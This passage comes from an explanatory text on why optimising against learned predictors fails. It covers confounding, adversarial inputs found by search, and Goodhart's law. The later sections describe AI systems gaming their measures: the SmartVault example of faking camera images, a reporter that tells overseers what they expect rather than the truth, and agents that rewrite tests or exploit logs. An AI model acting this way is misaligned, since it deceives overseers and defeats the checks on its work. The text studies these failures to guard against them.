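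The theorem rules out any constant fraction $\alpha$, even when the measurements contain no noise, the algorithm has unlimited computing time, and the analyst can choose the most helpful sampling distribution. The limit given earlier, $2^{-\Omega(\sqrt{\log n})}$, applies when the number of people is at most a fixed power of $n$ ($\Omega$ stands for at least some constant multiple). If the number of people can be exponentially large, no algorithm can guarantee better than $n^{-1/5+\epsilon}$ for any $\epsilon > 0$. For 100,000 messengers, that would be roughly a tenth of the best value, ignoring constants.

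The proof uses two kinds of group whose members look alike until many of them act together. Suppose that each member of a good group reaches one new person. In a bad group, each member reaches a random selection of the same $m$ people, one on average, so the members increasingly reach people whom others have already reached. On average, $y$ of them together reach

$$m\left(1 - (1 - 1/m)^y\right)$$

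people. With $m = 1{,}000$, three members reach 2.997 people, almost the same as three good messengers. But ten thousand members still reach only about 1,000 people, whereas ten thousand good messengers reach 10,000. A difference of 0.003 would be visible in noiseless data, so Balkanski and colleagues combine several functions of this kind until the two groups have exactly the same value for any small number of members.

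They then divide a small share of the messengers, picked at random, into many groups of $k$, only one of which is good. A small or medium-sized sample contains at most a handful from any one group, too few to show which group is good. A large sample doesn't show it either, because it contains so many of the remaining messengers, the great majority, that together they reach everyone. The algorithm may work out who belongs to which group, but it still has to guess which group is good. Spreading its choice over all the groups doesn't help much, because it then picks only a small part of the good one.

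The same construction explains why these functions are easy to learn. A fresh sample from the same distribution is also too small or too masked for its value to depend on which group is good. A model can therefore have close to zero held-out error without capturing which group is good, the one fact needed for the decision.

The problem also occurs with smooth functions. Qian and colleagues summarise a later result by Balkanski and Singer for convex functions, which are bowl-shaped and therefore easy to minimise if you can evaluate them at any point. For some learnable classes of convex functions with values between 0 and 1, no algorithm using polynomially many samples can guarantee a value closer than about 0.5 to the minimum.

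These are worst-case results for specially constructed functions, and other functions are much easier to optimise. If the messengers' contributions add up and the samples include each messenger independently, the analyst can compare the average value of samples with and without each messenger. Picking the $k$ messengers with the largest differences gets almost the best possible value. Balkanski and colleagues also show that an analyst can find the best choice when a set is worth only as much as its best member, even though the samples don't allow accurate predictions for every set. *Optimization from Structured Samples for Coverage Functions* (2020) studies samples that also contain information about the function's structure, such as which people the messengers reached and not just how many. With suitable sampling distributions, this extra information lets an algorithm guarantee a constant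 fraction of the best value, though some distributions are too uninformative even for that.

### Accuracy along the search path

Qian and colleagues answer the impossibility results with their condition of accuracy along the search path. They call a class of functions algorithm-dependent learnable if, with high probability, the learned model satisfies

$$(1-\beta)\,f(a) \;\le\; \hat f(a) \;\le\; (1+\beta)\,f(a)$$

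at every $a$ that the search evaluates while it runs on $\hat f$.

One of their theorems concerns greedy search, which starts with no messengers and repeatedly adds the one that raises the predicted value most. With exact values, greedy search for $k$ messengers reaches at least $1-(1-1/k)^k$ of the best value. If the model is accurate to within $\beta$ along the path, and we write $r = (1-\beta)/(1+\beta)$, the guarantee becomes

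$$\frac{r/k}{1 - r(1-1/k)}\left(1 - r^k(1-1/k)^k\right).$$

A 1 per cent error lowers the guaranteed fraction from 65 to 59 per cent when choosing 10 messengers, and from 63 to 31 per cent when choosing 100. The guarantee weakens because each choice builds on earlier ones, so longer searches need more accurate models.

A search that follows gradients needs accurate slopes instead of accurate values. For convex minimisation, Qian and colleagues consider a search that repeatedly steps downhill and returns the average of the points it visited. If the model's gradient is wrong by at most $\zeta$ at each visited point, the result is within

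$$\frac{(G+\zeta)D}{\sqrt{T}} + \zeta D$$

of the minimum, where $G$ is the largest true gradient, $D$ is the largest distance between two allowed points and $T$ is the number of steps. More steps shrink the first term but not the second. In the farm example, the line has a slope of 0.04 everywhere, while the true slope is zero at a dose of 80 and −0.08 at 160. The search keeps raising the dose through a region where the yield is falling, so its path goes exactly where the slope is most wrong.

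The theorems are compatible with the impossibility theorem because they assume this accuracy and do not show how to get it from a fixed dataset. The assumption is also stronger than the word "path" suggests, because greedy search evaluates many sets that it then rejects. To choose 10 messengers out of 1,000, it evaluates 9,955 sets. For the coverage functions in the impossibility theorem, no learning method can provide this accuracy from samples, because greedy search could then optimise well, which Balkanski and colleagues proved impossible.

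Qian and colleagues also propose a practical method that builds artificial paths of successively better designs from the data and trains a generative model on them. Across five standard design tasks, its average rank was 3.1, the best of 25 methods. They say their theorems motivate the method but provide no formal guarantee for it, because the artificial paths may differ from those a real search would take.

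### When acting changes what the inputs predict

A recommendation can fail even on inputs similar to those in the training data if the relationship between input and outcome depended on how people used to act. In the cases so far, only the choice of actions changed, and a given action had the same effect whether it appeared in the data or came from the model.

Suppose that on another farm fertiliser has no effect, and yield is $3+s$, where soil quality $s$ varies evenly from −2 to 2. The farmer gives better soil more fertiliser, at a dose of $40+10s$. Yield across the fields is therefore $0.1x - 1$ at a dose of $x$, and a straight line predicts every held-out field perfectly. The farmer follows the model's recommendation of a dose of 60 for every field, with a predicted yield of 5. The average yield stays at 3, and the farmer has paid for more fertiliser. Soil quality is a confounder because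 it influences both the action and the outcome.

The coverage bound does not guarantee an accurate prediction here, even though doses near 60 were common enough and the held-out error is zero. The bound uses the error relative to $f$, the yield that a dose would cause. The held-out test compares predictions with the yields observed with each dose, which also reflect the soil.

Medical records contain many such relationships. In one project, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. One model, which produced readable rules, learned that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than others. The pattern was real, but according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, it existed only because asthmatics got fast and aggressive treatment. The plan was to use the predictions to pick low-risk patients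 for treatment outside hospital, which could have deprived asthmatics of the care that lowered their risk.

Suppose 5 per cent of asthmatics die with intensive treatment and 20 per cent would die at home, while 10 per cent of other patients die under ordinary hospital care. If all asthmatics in the data had intensive treatment, an accurate model predicts a 5 per cent risk for them and 10 per cent for the others. A hospital that used these predictions to send its lowest-risk patients home would send the asthmatics, and their risk of death would rise from 5 to 20 per cent.

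Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project, but the researchers judged them too risky for real patients and used logistic regression instead. A neural network could have learned the same pattern about asthma without anyone noticing. Deleting asthma from the model would not have been enough, because other factors showed a similar pattern. Caruana (2022) reports that a readable pneumonia model also linked a history of chest pain, a history of heart disease and an obstructed airway to lower risk. He says the model is good for health insurers but needs repair before doctors use it to decide on treatment. Insurers want to know how many patients will die under current care, and a model fitted to current care can predict that.

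The difference can be written down for a treatment that a patient either gets or doesn't. Let $\pi_0(x)$ be the proportion of past patients with characteristics $x$ who got the treatment, and let $Y_1$ and $Y_0$ be the outcomes with and without it. If the choice of treatment depended on nothing else that affects the outcome, an accurate prediction from the records is

$$\hat f(x) = \pi_0(x)\,\mathbb{E}[Y_1 \mid x] + (1-\pi_0(x))\,\mathbb{E}[Y_0 \mid x].$$

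This is an average over past treatment habits. A doctor deciding whether to treat needs the two expectations separately and can't get either from $\hat f(x)$ alone. *The risks of risk assessment* (2024) calls such gaps between prediction and treatment decisions causal blind spots.

### Harmful models that keep predicting well

Monitoring a model's accuracy after doctors start using it may not reveal the harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. The hospital predicts six-month survival from tumour growth and gives radiotherapy only to the patients with the best prospects, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws treatment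 from the patients it helps.

Suppose half the patients have slow tumours and half have fast ones. When everyone got the therapy, 70 per cent of patients with slow tumours and 40 per cent of those with fast ones survived for six months. The therapy doesn't change survival for patients with slow tumours, but without it only 20 per cent of those with fast tumours survive that long. Under the new policy, overall six-month survival falls from 55 to 45 per cent.

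Medical researchers often judge a model by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died, counting ties as half. With these figures, the AUC rises from 0.65 to 0.75 because the model predicted that patients with fast tumours would do worse, and withdrawing their treatment widened the gap in survival between them and the other patients.

A beneficial model can look worse for the same reason. Suppose 30 per cent of high-risk patients and 10 per cent of low-risk patients have heart attacks, and the two groups are equally large. A model identifies the high-risk group, doctors give those patients a drug, and their heart attack rate falls to 15 per cent. The overall rate falls from 20 to 12.5 per cent, but the AUC drops from 0.66 to 0.56. A hospital that judged the model by its AUC might stop using it.

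van Amsterdam and colleagues prove when each case occurs in a simple setting with one yes-or-no patient characteristic, one treatment and a past policy of treating everyone or no one. When doctors treat the patients with the best predicted survival, for example, a rising AUC means harm if everyone used to get the treatment and benefit if no one did. In their simulations, harm with a rising AUC also appeared at ordinary treatment effects, and some of the AUC gains exceeded 0.1. Whether the same rules hold for many characteristics, or for past policies that already varied between patients, remains open.

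Checking calibration, meaning whether predicted risks match observed rates, doesn't show whether using a model helps patients either. In the same setting, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated both before and after its introduction has made no difference to patients, because doctors either treated everyone as before or changed the treatment only where it has no effect. In both worked examples the model loses its calibration, although outcomes get worse in one and better in the other. Survival with fast tumours drops from the predicted 40 per cent to 20, while heart attacks in the high-risk group drop from 30 per cent to 15. Comparing outcomes before and after the model's introduction would show the direction of the change, but other changes in care during the same period could account for it.

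Real treatment rules sometimes follow similar reasoning. Doctors use prognostic scores for small-cell lung cancer, such as the Manchester score, partly to avoid overtreating patients with poor prospects. This may do no harm, since those patients may benefit little from the treatment. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical rule for ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The rule excludes patients whose predicted survival is below 10 per cent, including some who have had stem-cell transplants. If the technology later improves enough to save them, the hospital may never find out, because none of them get the treatment. Recommender systems have a related problem, since their click logs cover only what earlier versions showed.

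### Predicting what an action would do

Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend models that predict the outcome under each possible treatment, an approach called prediction under intervention. For a pneumonia patient with asthma, such a model would estimate the risk with intensive treatment and the risk at home. A hospital could then compare the two instead of ranking patients by their risk under past care.

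A model that includes treatment as an input can still misjudge the treatment's effect. If doctors gave the most aggressive treatment to the sickest patients, for example, the treatment could appear harmful in the records. To separate its effect from the reasons for giving it, the analyst needs records of everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome, or data from a trial that assigned treatment at random. To find out whether using a model improves care, van Amsterdam and colleagues prefer a trial that randomly gives some caregivers access to the model and compares their patients' outcomes with those of the other caregivers' patients.

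Records also have to include similar patients who got each treatment. If every asthmatic in the pneumonia data had intensive treatment, the data include asthma and home treatment separately but never together. That combination is out of distribution, so any prediction for it relies on assumptions that can't be checked against the records.

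## Adversarial inputs found by the search itself

A model with thousands of input variables can be badly wrong very close to cases it predicts well, and a search for a high score tends to find those errors. The search then returns an adversarial input, even though nobody is trying to fool the model.

To train a neural network, a computer calculates how the prediction error would change with each parameter and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Gradient ascent, a search that changes the inputs in small steps to raise the predicted value, uses nearly the same calculation, but it holds the parameters fixed and calculates how the predicted value would change with each input.

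The predicted value is the true value plus the error, so its gradient is also a sum, $\nabla \hat f = \nabla f + \nabla e$. A small step of size $\eta$ along it changes the true value and the error by about

$$\Delta f \approx \eta\left(\|\nabla f\|^2 + \nabla f\cdot\nabla e\right), \qquad \Delta e \approx \eta\left(\|\nabla e\|^2 + \nabla f\cdot\nabla e\right).$$

If the two slopes are unrelated, the product $\nabla f\cdot\nabla e$ is close to zero, and both the true value and the error rise. If the error's slope is also three times as steep as the true slope, 90 per cent of the predicted gain is error. If the error rises where the true value falls, the product is negative, and the true value can drop while the prediction keeps rising.

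People who want to fool a model use the same search procedure on purpose. Trabucco and colleagues run 50 steps of gradient ascent from known designs, first to produce adversarial inputs for training and then to search for their final design. A planner that searches for actions using a learned world model can find adversarial plans in the same way.

### Many small changes in the same direction

Researchers first studied these errors in image classifiers. They found that tiny changes to a picture, often invisible to people, could make a network confidently mislabel it. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a simple explanation based on linear models.

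A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Suppose each input may change by at most $\epsilon$. The score rises most if inputs with positive weights go up by $\epsilon$ and inputs with negative weights go down by $\epsilon$. With $n$ inputs and weights of average absolute value $m$, the total rise is $\epsilon m n$.

With 10,000 inputs, weights of size 0.1 and changes of 0.01, the score rises by 0.01 × 0.1 × 10,000 = 10 if each change has the same sign as its weight. If the signs are random, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically moves by 0.01 × 0.1 × √10,000 = 0.1. The best of a million random sets of changes would raise it by only about 0.49. With 100 inputs, aligned changes would add 0.1 and random ones about 0.01, so the advantage of aligning them grows with the square root of the number of inputs.

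Goodfellow and colleagues argued that popular types of neural network behave almost linearly because that makes them easier to train. To test this, they changed every pixel of an image by the same amount in a single step, each in whichever direction made the correct label less likely. People could still read handwritten digits after changes of 0.25 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. A type of network that normally gets about 1 per cent of digits wrong misclassified 89.4 per cent of the altered ones, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent. Training it on randomly altered digits barely helped, leaving its error rate on the adversarial ones between 86 and 91 per cent. Another type of network, which gives high scores only near particular known patterns, misclassified 55.4 per cent of the adversarial digits, but with an average confidence of 1.2 per cent.

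Later measurements contradict part of this account. If networks were close to linear around each image, the path from an image to its adversarial version should be nearly straight. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found significant bends even for small changes to the image, and more of them in the adversarial direction than in random ones. The strict linear explanation therefore fails, but the arithmetic is still useful because small effects can add up along a bent path if the score rises along most of it.

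Another explanation for adversarial inputs is the high number of dimensions. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) derives an upper limit on the average distance from a point on a high-dimensional sphere to the nearest error. The limit depends on the error rate but not on the type of model. For example, if a model is wrong on 1 per cent of a sphere of radius 1 in 10,000 dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about 0.023, while two random points are about 1.41 apart. A model with a low test error can therefore still make mistakes close to almost every input. Real data have a more complicated shape than a sphere, so the exact limit may not apply to them.

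### How these errors differ from noise and extrapolation

A slightly altered image of a digit still shows the same digit, so any change in the network's classification is an error. A small change to a design, however, might really improve it, so a predicted rise of 10 could be partly or wholly real.

Suppose a machine has 10,000 settings in 5,000 pairs, and none of the settings affects the output. Operators have always given both settings in a pair the same value. A linear model gives the settings in each pair weights of 0.1 and −0.1, which cancel in every past case, so the model makes no error on held-out data. A search then raises the setting with the positive weight in each pair by 0.01 and lowers the other by 0.01. The predicted output rises by 10 but the true output doesn't change, so the entire predicted gain is error.

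More data of the same kind would reduce noise in an estimate, but it wouldn't correct this error. Each small fitting step adjusts both weights in a pair by the same amount, so the difference between their random starting values remains. The error is also repeatable, since the same changes to the inputs add 10 to the score whatever the inputs were to begin with.

The fertiliser dose of 160 was a simpler failure because it was far outside the observed range, and the model would have predicted poorly at any dose near it. Goodfellow and colleagues found the same kind of failure without any search when they gave a digit classifier images of random noise. The classifier assigned some digit a probability above 50 per cent for 98.35 per cent of the images. In the machine example, every setting can stay within its observed range while the combination is new, as with the field that had much fertiliser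 and little water. Checking the differences within pairs would reveal this at once.

Averaging several models may not remove such errors, even though refitting the machine's model from new random weights would change which settings the search raises. Goodfellow and colleagues averaged twelve networks trained from different random starts. The group's error rate was 91.1 per cent when they altered the digits to fool the whole group, and 87.9 per cent when they altered them to fool only one member. The networks had evidently learned much the same weaknesses, so a second model would often have made the same mistake as the first.

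### Gradient ascent on real design problems

Trabucco and colleagues tested ordinary gradient ascent, with no guard against overestimates, on seven offline design tasks. Each run proposed 128 designs. In the table, "best" is the highest score among them and "median" is the middle one, averaged over eight runs. CMA-ES is a search method that does not use gradients. Higher scores are better, but only scores in the same row can be compared.

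| Task | Source of the final score | Best design in the data | Gradient ascent, best | Gradient ascent, median | CMA-ES, best | CMA-ES, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluorescent protein | Learned model | 0.789 | 0.864 | 0.838 | 0.054 | 0.047 |
| DNA for ribosome loading | Learned model | 0.593 | 0.695 | 0.593 | 0.707 | 0.612 |
| Superconductor | Learned model | 0.399 | 0.518 | 0.476 | 0.465 | 0.379 |
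| DNA binding | Lookup table | 0.439 | 0.977 | 0.609 | 0.953 | 0.537 |
| Ant robot body | Simulation | 0.565 | 0.293 | 0.134 | 1.214 | −0.045 |
| D'Kitty robot body | Simulation | 0.884 | 0.874 | 0.509 | 0.724 | 0.684 |
| Hopper robot controller | Simulation | 1.0 | 1.035 | 0.092 | 0.604 | −0.033 |

The best of gradient ascent's 128 designs beat the best design in the data on five of the seven tasks, although for the Hopper robot the margin was tiny compared with the variation between runs. Finding that best design requires measuring all 128, so the median score is a better guide for someone who can act on only one recommendation. The median was higher than the score of the best known design on three tasks, equal on one and far lower on the three robot tasks.

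The number of steps also matters. Trabucco and colleagues tracked the true score of the best design during the search. Ordinary gradient ascent could do well if they picked the number of steps by hand, but with more steps the true score soon fell. The predicted score doesn't show this fall, because it keeps rising as long as the steps are small enough. An analyst working offline can't see the true score, and so doesn't know when to stop. Damani and colleagues saw the same pattern in their laboratory experiment with virus shells.

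For the Ant robot, averaging the predictions of several models raised the best score from 0.293 to 0.445, but a design already in the data scored 0.565.

### When another learned model gives the final score

The tasks come from *Design-Bench* (2022), a collection of offline design problems. For the DNA-binding task, researchers had measured all 65,536 possible sequences of eight letters, so a new design's true score can be looked up. For the protein, superconductor and other DNA tasks, another learned model predicted how well the proposed designs would work, without anyone making them.

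That second model was trained on a larger dataset with better designs, so its predictions are informative. But it may share errors with the model the search used, particularly for strange designs that neither dataset contains. A design that both models score too high then counts as a success. The second model can also score a good design too low, which makes the search look worse than it was. In another task in the collection, which involves drug-like molecules, the second model's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.71 with measured results on held-out molecules. Those were ordinary molecules, and the correlation may be lower for the unusual ones that a search proposes.

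In the table, gradient ascent has a good median on all three tasks scored by a learned model and a bad one on all three scored by simulation. The learned models might be missing failures, but the robot tasks also differ in other ways (the Hopper controller, for example, has 5,126 inputs), so we can't tell from this comparison. The protein task also seems poor at separating methods, since eight of the ten that Trabucco and colleagues compared scored 0.864 or 0.865. The simulated robots therefore provide the strongest evidence that gradient ascent can go badly wrong, and the DNA-binding task is good evidence that it can also work.

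### A dispute over optimised molecules

Another way to check for adversarial inputs is to score the results with models that the search did not use. Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues did this for drug design in *On failure modes in molecule generation and optimization* (2019). They used three datasets of 667 to 842 molecules, each recording which molecules were active against a particular protein. They split each dataset in half, trained one model on the first half, and searched for molecules that it scored highly. They also trained two control models, one on the same half with a different random seed and one on the other half. All three models were random forests, which combine many decision trees, and a molecule's score was the share of trees that predicted it was active.

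As the search went on, scores from the model it was optimising against rose, but scores from the control models lagged behind and sometimes fell. Renz and colleagues concluded that the search was exploiting quirks of the first model and its training data.

In *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022) reproduced the gap but questioned the explanation. Renz and colleagues had assumed that the three models would give similar scores to ordinary high-scoring molecules. To test that, Langevin and colleagues set aside 10 per cent of each dataset before training and added close chemical variants of these molecules to get smoother estimates. Among the held-out molecules and variants that the first model scored highest, its scores already differed from those of the model trained on the other half by about 0.3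 on average. For one protein, the top molecules scored between 0.5 and 0.6 on the first model and below 0.2 on the control.

The optimiser's curse would produce such a gap even among molecules from an ordinary catalogue. Each dataset contained only 40 to 140 active molecules, so models trained on different halves could easily disagree about which other molecules were promising.

Langevin and colleagues then calculated the control scores expected at each stage of the search, based on ordinary molecules with the same score on the first model. The observed control scores never fell below the range that should contain 95 per cent of molecules. This test is lenient because the range describes individual molecules, while the observed scores were averages, and an average can shift a long way without leaving such a range. The comparison also requires ordinary molecules that score as highly as the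 optimised ones, and there may be few or none.

They also built two tasks in which the models agreed on ordinary molecules. In one, they paired similar molecules and put one from each pair in each half of the data. In the other, they used larger forests with less detailed trees. The gap between optimised and control scores largely disappeared. However, they also started the search from the held-out molecules instead of a random selection from a large chemical database, so it's unclear how much each change contributed.

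Renz and colleagues' experiment shows that a high score on one model may not hold up on another, but it does not show that the search caused the difference. Langevin and colleagues' reply shows that the models' disagreement on ordinary molecules could account for it. They acknowledge that this does not rule out the search having exploited the model, and even in the new tasks some of the molecules made little sense as drugs.

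An analyst can separate the two explanations by comparing ordinary and optimised molecules that have the same score on the first model. Suppose ordinary molecules with a score of 0.55 average 0.20 on the control. If optimised molecules with a score of 0.55 also average 0.20, the gap of 0.35 existed without the search. If they average 0.05, the search has widened the gap by 0.15. To find out which model is right, someone still has to make the molecules and measure their activity.

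### Patterns that really do predict

Even perfect agreement between control models wouldn't prove that a design is good, because the models may all rely on the same pattern. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that many adversarial examples arise this way, because the tiny changes contain patterns that people can't see but that help to predict the label in ordinary data.

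They tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They made tiny changes to a photograph of, say, a dog until a trained network classified it as a cat, then labelled it "cat", although it still looked like a dog. After doing this to the whole training set with random target classes, they trained a new network on the mislabelled pictures. It correctly classified 63.3 per cent of unaltered photographs, compared with 10 per cent by guessing and 95.3 per cent after normal training. In a harder version, they always changed a given class into the same wrong class, so that the features people could see consistently indicated the wrong answer. The new network still got 43.7 per cent right. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and got 62.0 and 33.4 per cent.

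Adversarial inputs can still be errors even when they rely on patterns that predicted outcomes in past data. A pattern can predict an outcome without causing it, as fertiliser did on the farm where only the soil mattered. If a search changes such a pattern while the outcome stays the same, the prediction is too high.

Ilyas and colleagues' result has a different implication for design than for images. The correct label for a photograph depends on what people see in it, so a change they can't see doesn't alter the label. A protein's brightness doesn't depend on human perception, so a change that looks meaningless to an expert may still increase it. An odd-looking recommendation could therefore be an adversarial input or a discovery, and the only way to find out is to measure the protein.

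Not every adversarial example uses a pattern shared by other networks. Crawford and colleagues trained four more copies of a network from different random starts and tested them on adversarial images made for the original. When each colour value could change by at most 3 on a scale of 0 to 255, about 40 per cent of the successful images barely affected the copies. With changes of up to 8, only 0.2 per cent did. Control models can therefore help detect errors peculiar to one network, but in this experiment they detected almost none at the larger limit.

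Errors specific to one network were also easy to undo. When Crawford and colleagues flipped, cropped or slightly rotated images made to fool only the original network, that network gave the correct label again about 86 per cent of the time. With ordinary adversarial images, it still gave the same wrong label about 95 per cent of the time. Rescoring slightly altered versions of a design might therefore expose some errors, but it would miss those that come from a pattern shared by many models.

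### Searching without gradients

All three search methods in the molecule dispute worked without gradients. A random forest's score changes in jumps, so it has no useful slope to follow. Each search proposed new molecules, kept or learned from those with high scores, and used them to propose more.

In the linear example, a million random changes raised the score by at most 0.49, compared with 10 for the gradient. But a search can move one input variable at a time, first up and then down, and keep any change that raises the score. This search finds the same adversarial input as the gradient, though more slowly, and reaches 10 in at most 20,000 trials.

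CMA-ES samples a set of candidates, shifts its sampling towards those with the highest predictions and samples again. In tests by Trabucco and colleagues, it was no safer than gradient ascent. It scored 0.054 on the protein task, where gradient ascent reached 0.864, and its median was below the best known design on all three robot tasks. Its best Ant design scored 1.214, far better than anything in the data, but most of its other proposals were poor, with a median of −0.045.

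The risk that a search will find adversarial inputs depends more on how far it can adjust its candidates to raise the score than on whether it uses gradients. Scoring a short list that an engineer drew up beforehand avoids this adjustment, but the highest-scoring design will still tend to perform worse than predicted because of the optimiser's curse.

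## Optimising a measurable substitute for the goal

In the failures described so far, the model wrongly predicted what the chosen action would do. A recommendation can also fail when the prediction is exactly right, if the predicted quantity is only a proxy for the real goal.

Write $m(a)$ for the average value the proxy would take after action $a$, and keep $f(a)$ for the value of the real goal. The error of the learned model then splits into two gaps:

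$$\hat f(a) - f(a) = \big[\hat f(a) - m(a)\big] + \big[m(a) - f(a)\big].$$

The first bracket is the model gap, the difference between the prediction and the quantity it predicts. The second is the goal gap, the difference between that quantity and what people want. More data of the same kind can narrow the model gap but not the goal gap, because the extra data are only more measurements of $m$.

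A call centre, for example, wants to solve customers' problems but records only how many calls its staff close. They close 8 calls and solve 7 problems an hour with a careful script, but close 12 and solve 5 with a hurried one. An analyst estimates the difference in closed calls from a few shifts' records, with a standard error of 4. If the centre uses whichever script looks better, it chooses the hurried one 84 per cent of the time and solves 5.3 problems an hour on average. With a hundred times as many records, the standard error falls to 0.4 and the hurried script looks better practically every time, so the more accurate estimate lowers the average to 5.0.

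The goal gap is 1 for the careful script and 7 for the hurried one, so it doesn't cancel out when the analyst compares the two scripts. A different kind of measurement would help, such as ringing customers a week later to ask if the problem came back.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys AI systems that score well without doing what their developers wanted. It calls the difference between the real goal and the score used in training the "proxy gap". This gap combines both brackets, so a developer who knows it is large still can't tell whether more data would help.

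### A perfect predictor of camera images

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a thought experiment in which the gap between the goal and its measurable substitute can cause a disaster on its own. A building called the SmartVault protects a diamond with many sensors and actuators, which are too complicated for the owner to operate. Given the camera images so far and a possible sequence of actions, a learned model predicts what the camera will show next. People rate how good the predicted videos look, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and a search looks for the actions whose predicted video the second model rates highest.

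Some actions make the video look good without protecting the diamond. Suppose that with ordinary locks the diamond stays in place 95 per cent of the time, and the camera shows it whenever it is there. Another plan puts a photograph of the diamond in front of the lens. The camera then shows a diamond 99 per cent of the time, but the real one stays in place only 50 per cent of the time. A perfect predictor predicts both camera figures correctly, so the search selects the photograph, with a predicted gain of 0.04. The goal gap is zero for the locks and 0.49 for the photograph, so the true gain is 0.04 − 0.49 = −0.45.

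More video would only help the predictor forecast the photograph more accurately, but more cameras would narrow the goal gap for any plan that couldn't fake the images from all of them. Christiano and colleagues think extra sensors are sensible but don't want to rely on them, partly because a more capable system might find plans that get round them. They also think it would be dangerous to need more and more sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it.

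Christiano and colleagues prefer an approach that uses information the predictor already has. To forecast the video correctly after someone tampers with the camera, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering internally. Developers could therefore add a part, called a reporter, that answers questions about what is happening in the room. They would train it on simple cases where people can be sure of the right answer, and hope that it also answers truthfully in cases people can't check.

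But two different reporters would pass that training. One translates the predictor's internal picture of the room into human terms. The other reports what a person would conclude from watching the video. Both answer correctly in every simple case, so the training data can't distinguish them. If the diamond is gone and the camera shows a photograph of it, the first reports that the diamond is gone and the second reports that it is safe. If the human labels contain mistakes, training favours the second reporter, because that reporter reproduces the mistakes. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the report, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

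In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove that no training method that rewards behaviour alone is certain to produce an honest AI system, even if all the feedback during training is correct. One of their examples is a system that answers questions about weather reports, which give temperature, rainfall and wind speed but not sunshine. The developers have no other source, so their feedback on an answer about sunshine can depend only on the other measurements. A system that gives whatever answer the developers would mark as correct earns the full reward in every situation, including new ones, so rewarding behaviour alone can't favour an honest system over it. The theorem doesn't show that dishonest systems are likely, and it doesn't rule out methods that examine a system's internal workings.

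Real systems already do cruder versions of this. Wang and colleagues' survey has a category for AI agents that interfere with the checks on them, for example by rewriting software tests or exploiting logs or camera angles.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

This kind of failure is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. It is popularly worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) point out that people use the phrase for several different failures, and they distinguish four.

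| Form | Why the measure and the goal come apart | Example | Related cause from earlier sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | A high score partly reflects favourable noise | Choosing basketball players by height alone | The optimiser's curse |
| Extremal | The old relationship breaks down at high scores | A wind gauge that reads too low in very strong winds | Out-of-distribution inputs |
| Causal | The action changes the relationship | Windmills that slow the wind at a windy site | Withdrawing the care that lowered asthmatics' risk |
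| Adversarial | Someone with other aims responds to the measure | People who breed cobras to claim a bounty | None |

In the regressional form, the measure equals the goal plus noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height. Height helps, so the tallest candidates are better than average, but the very tallest is probably not the best player. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this form as unavoidable because any inexact measure produces it.

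The extremal form has two versions. In the first, an analyst may have fitted too simple a relationship, like the straight line that led to a recommended fertiliser dose of 160. In the second, the relationship may change at some point, so that even a perfect fit to the observed range is wrong beyond it. For example, the wind gauge reads too low above its design limit, so a given reading can go with much more wind damage than an analyst would expect from the earlier records.

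The causal form of Goodhart's law requires someone to intervene. A planner with an accurate map of wind speeds may still get less power than expected, because a large group of windmills slows the wind. Manheim and Garrabrant also give the example of a teacher who changes pupils' grades, which raises the measure without improving their learning.

The adversarial form needs a second party who responds to the measure. According to a story that may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and some people started breeding cobras to collect it. A search can find an adversarial input without anyone responding to the measure, and that failure belongs to the extremal form despite the name.

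The four forms can't be divided neatly between the two gaps. Noise can come from a small dataset, which widens the model gap, or from a measure like height that reflects the goal imperfectly, which is part of the goal gap. The faulty wind gauge is purely a goal gap, because a model could predict its readings perfectly and still be wrong about the wind.

The effect of a stronger search depends on how the gap between the score and the goal is distributed. If the goal and the noise are independent and both normally distributed, a higher score always means a higher expected value of the goal, as the shrinkage formula implies. For other distributions, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the tail determines whether optimising too hard is useless or harmful. Harm is more likely when the tail is long, meaning that very large errors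 are rare but not negligible.

Searching more candidates can lead to a worse choice on average if the scoring is occasionally faulty. For example, a machine scores candidates whose true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its scores are exact, except that one time in a thousand, regardless of the candidate's quality, it adds 100. The top scorer of 10 candidates has an average true value of 1.52, and the top scorer of 100 averages 2.27. With 1,000 candidates, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one has a faulty score. When one does, the search picks a candidate because of the fault rather than its quality, and this lowers the overall average to 1.37. With 10,000 candidates, about ten have faulty scores and the search picks the best of those, so the average rises to about 1.50.

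### Measuring the strength of a search

Best-of-$n$ selection is the simplest search used with language models. The model writes $n$ answers to the same question, a reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring answer. There is no search when $n = 1$, and the search gets stronger as $n$ increases, so we can vary $n$ to study how results change with search strength.

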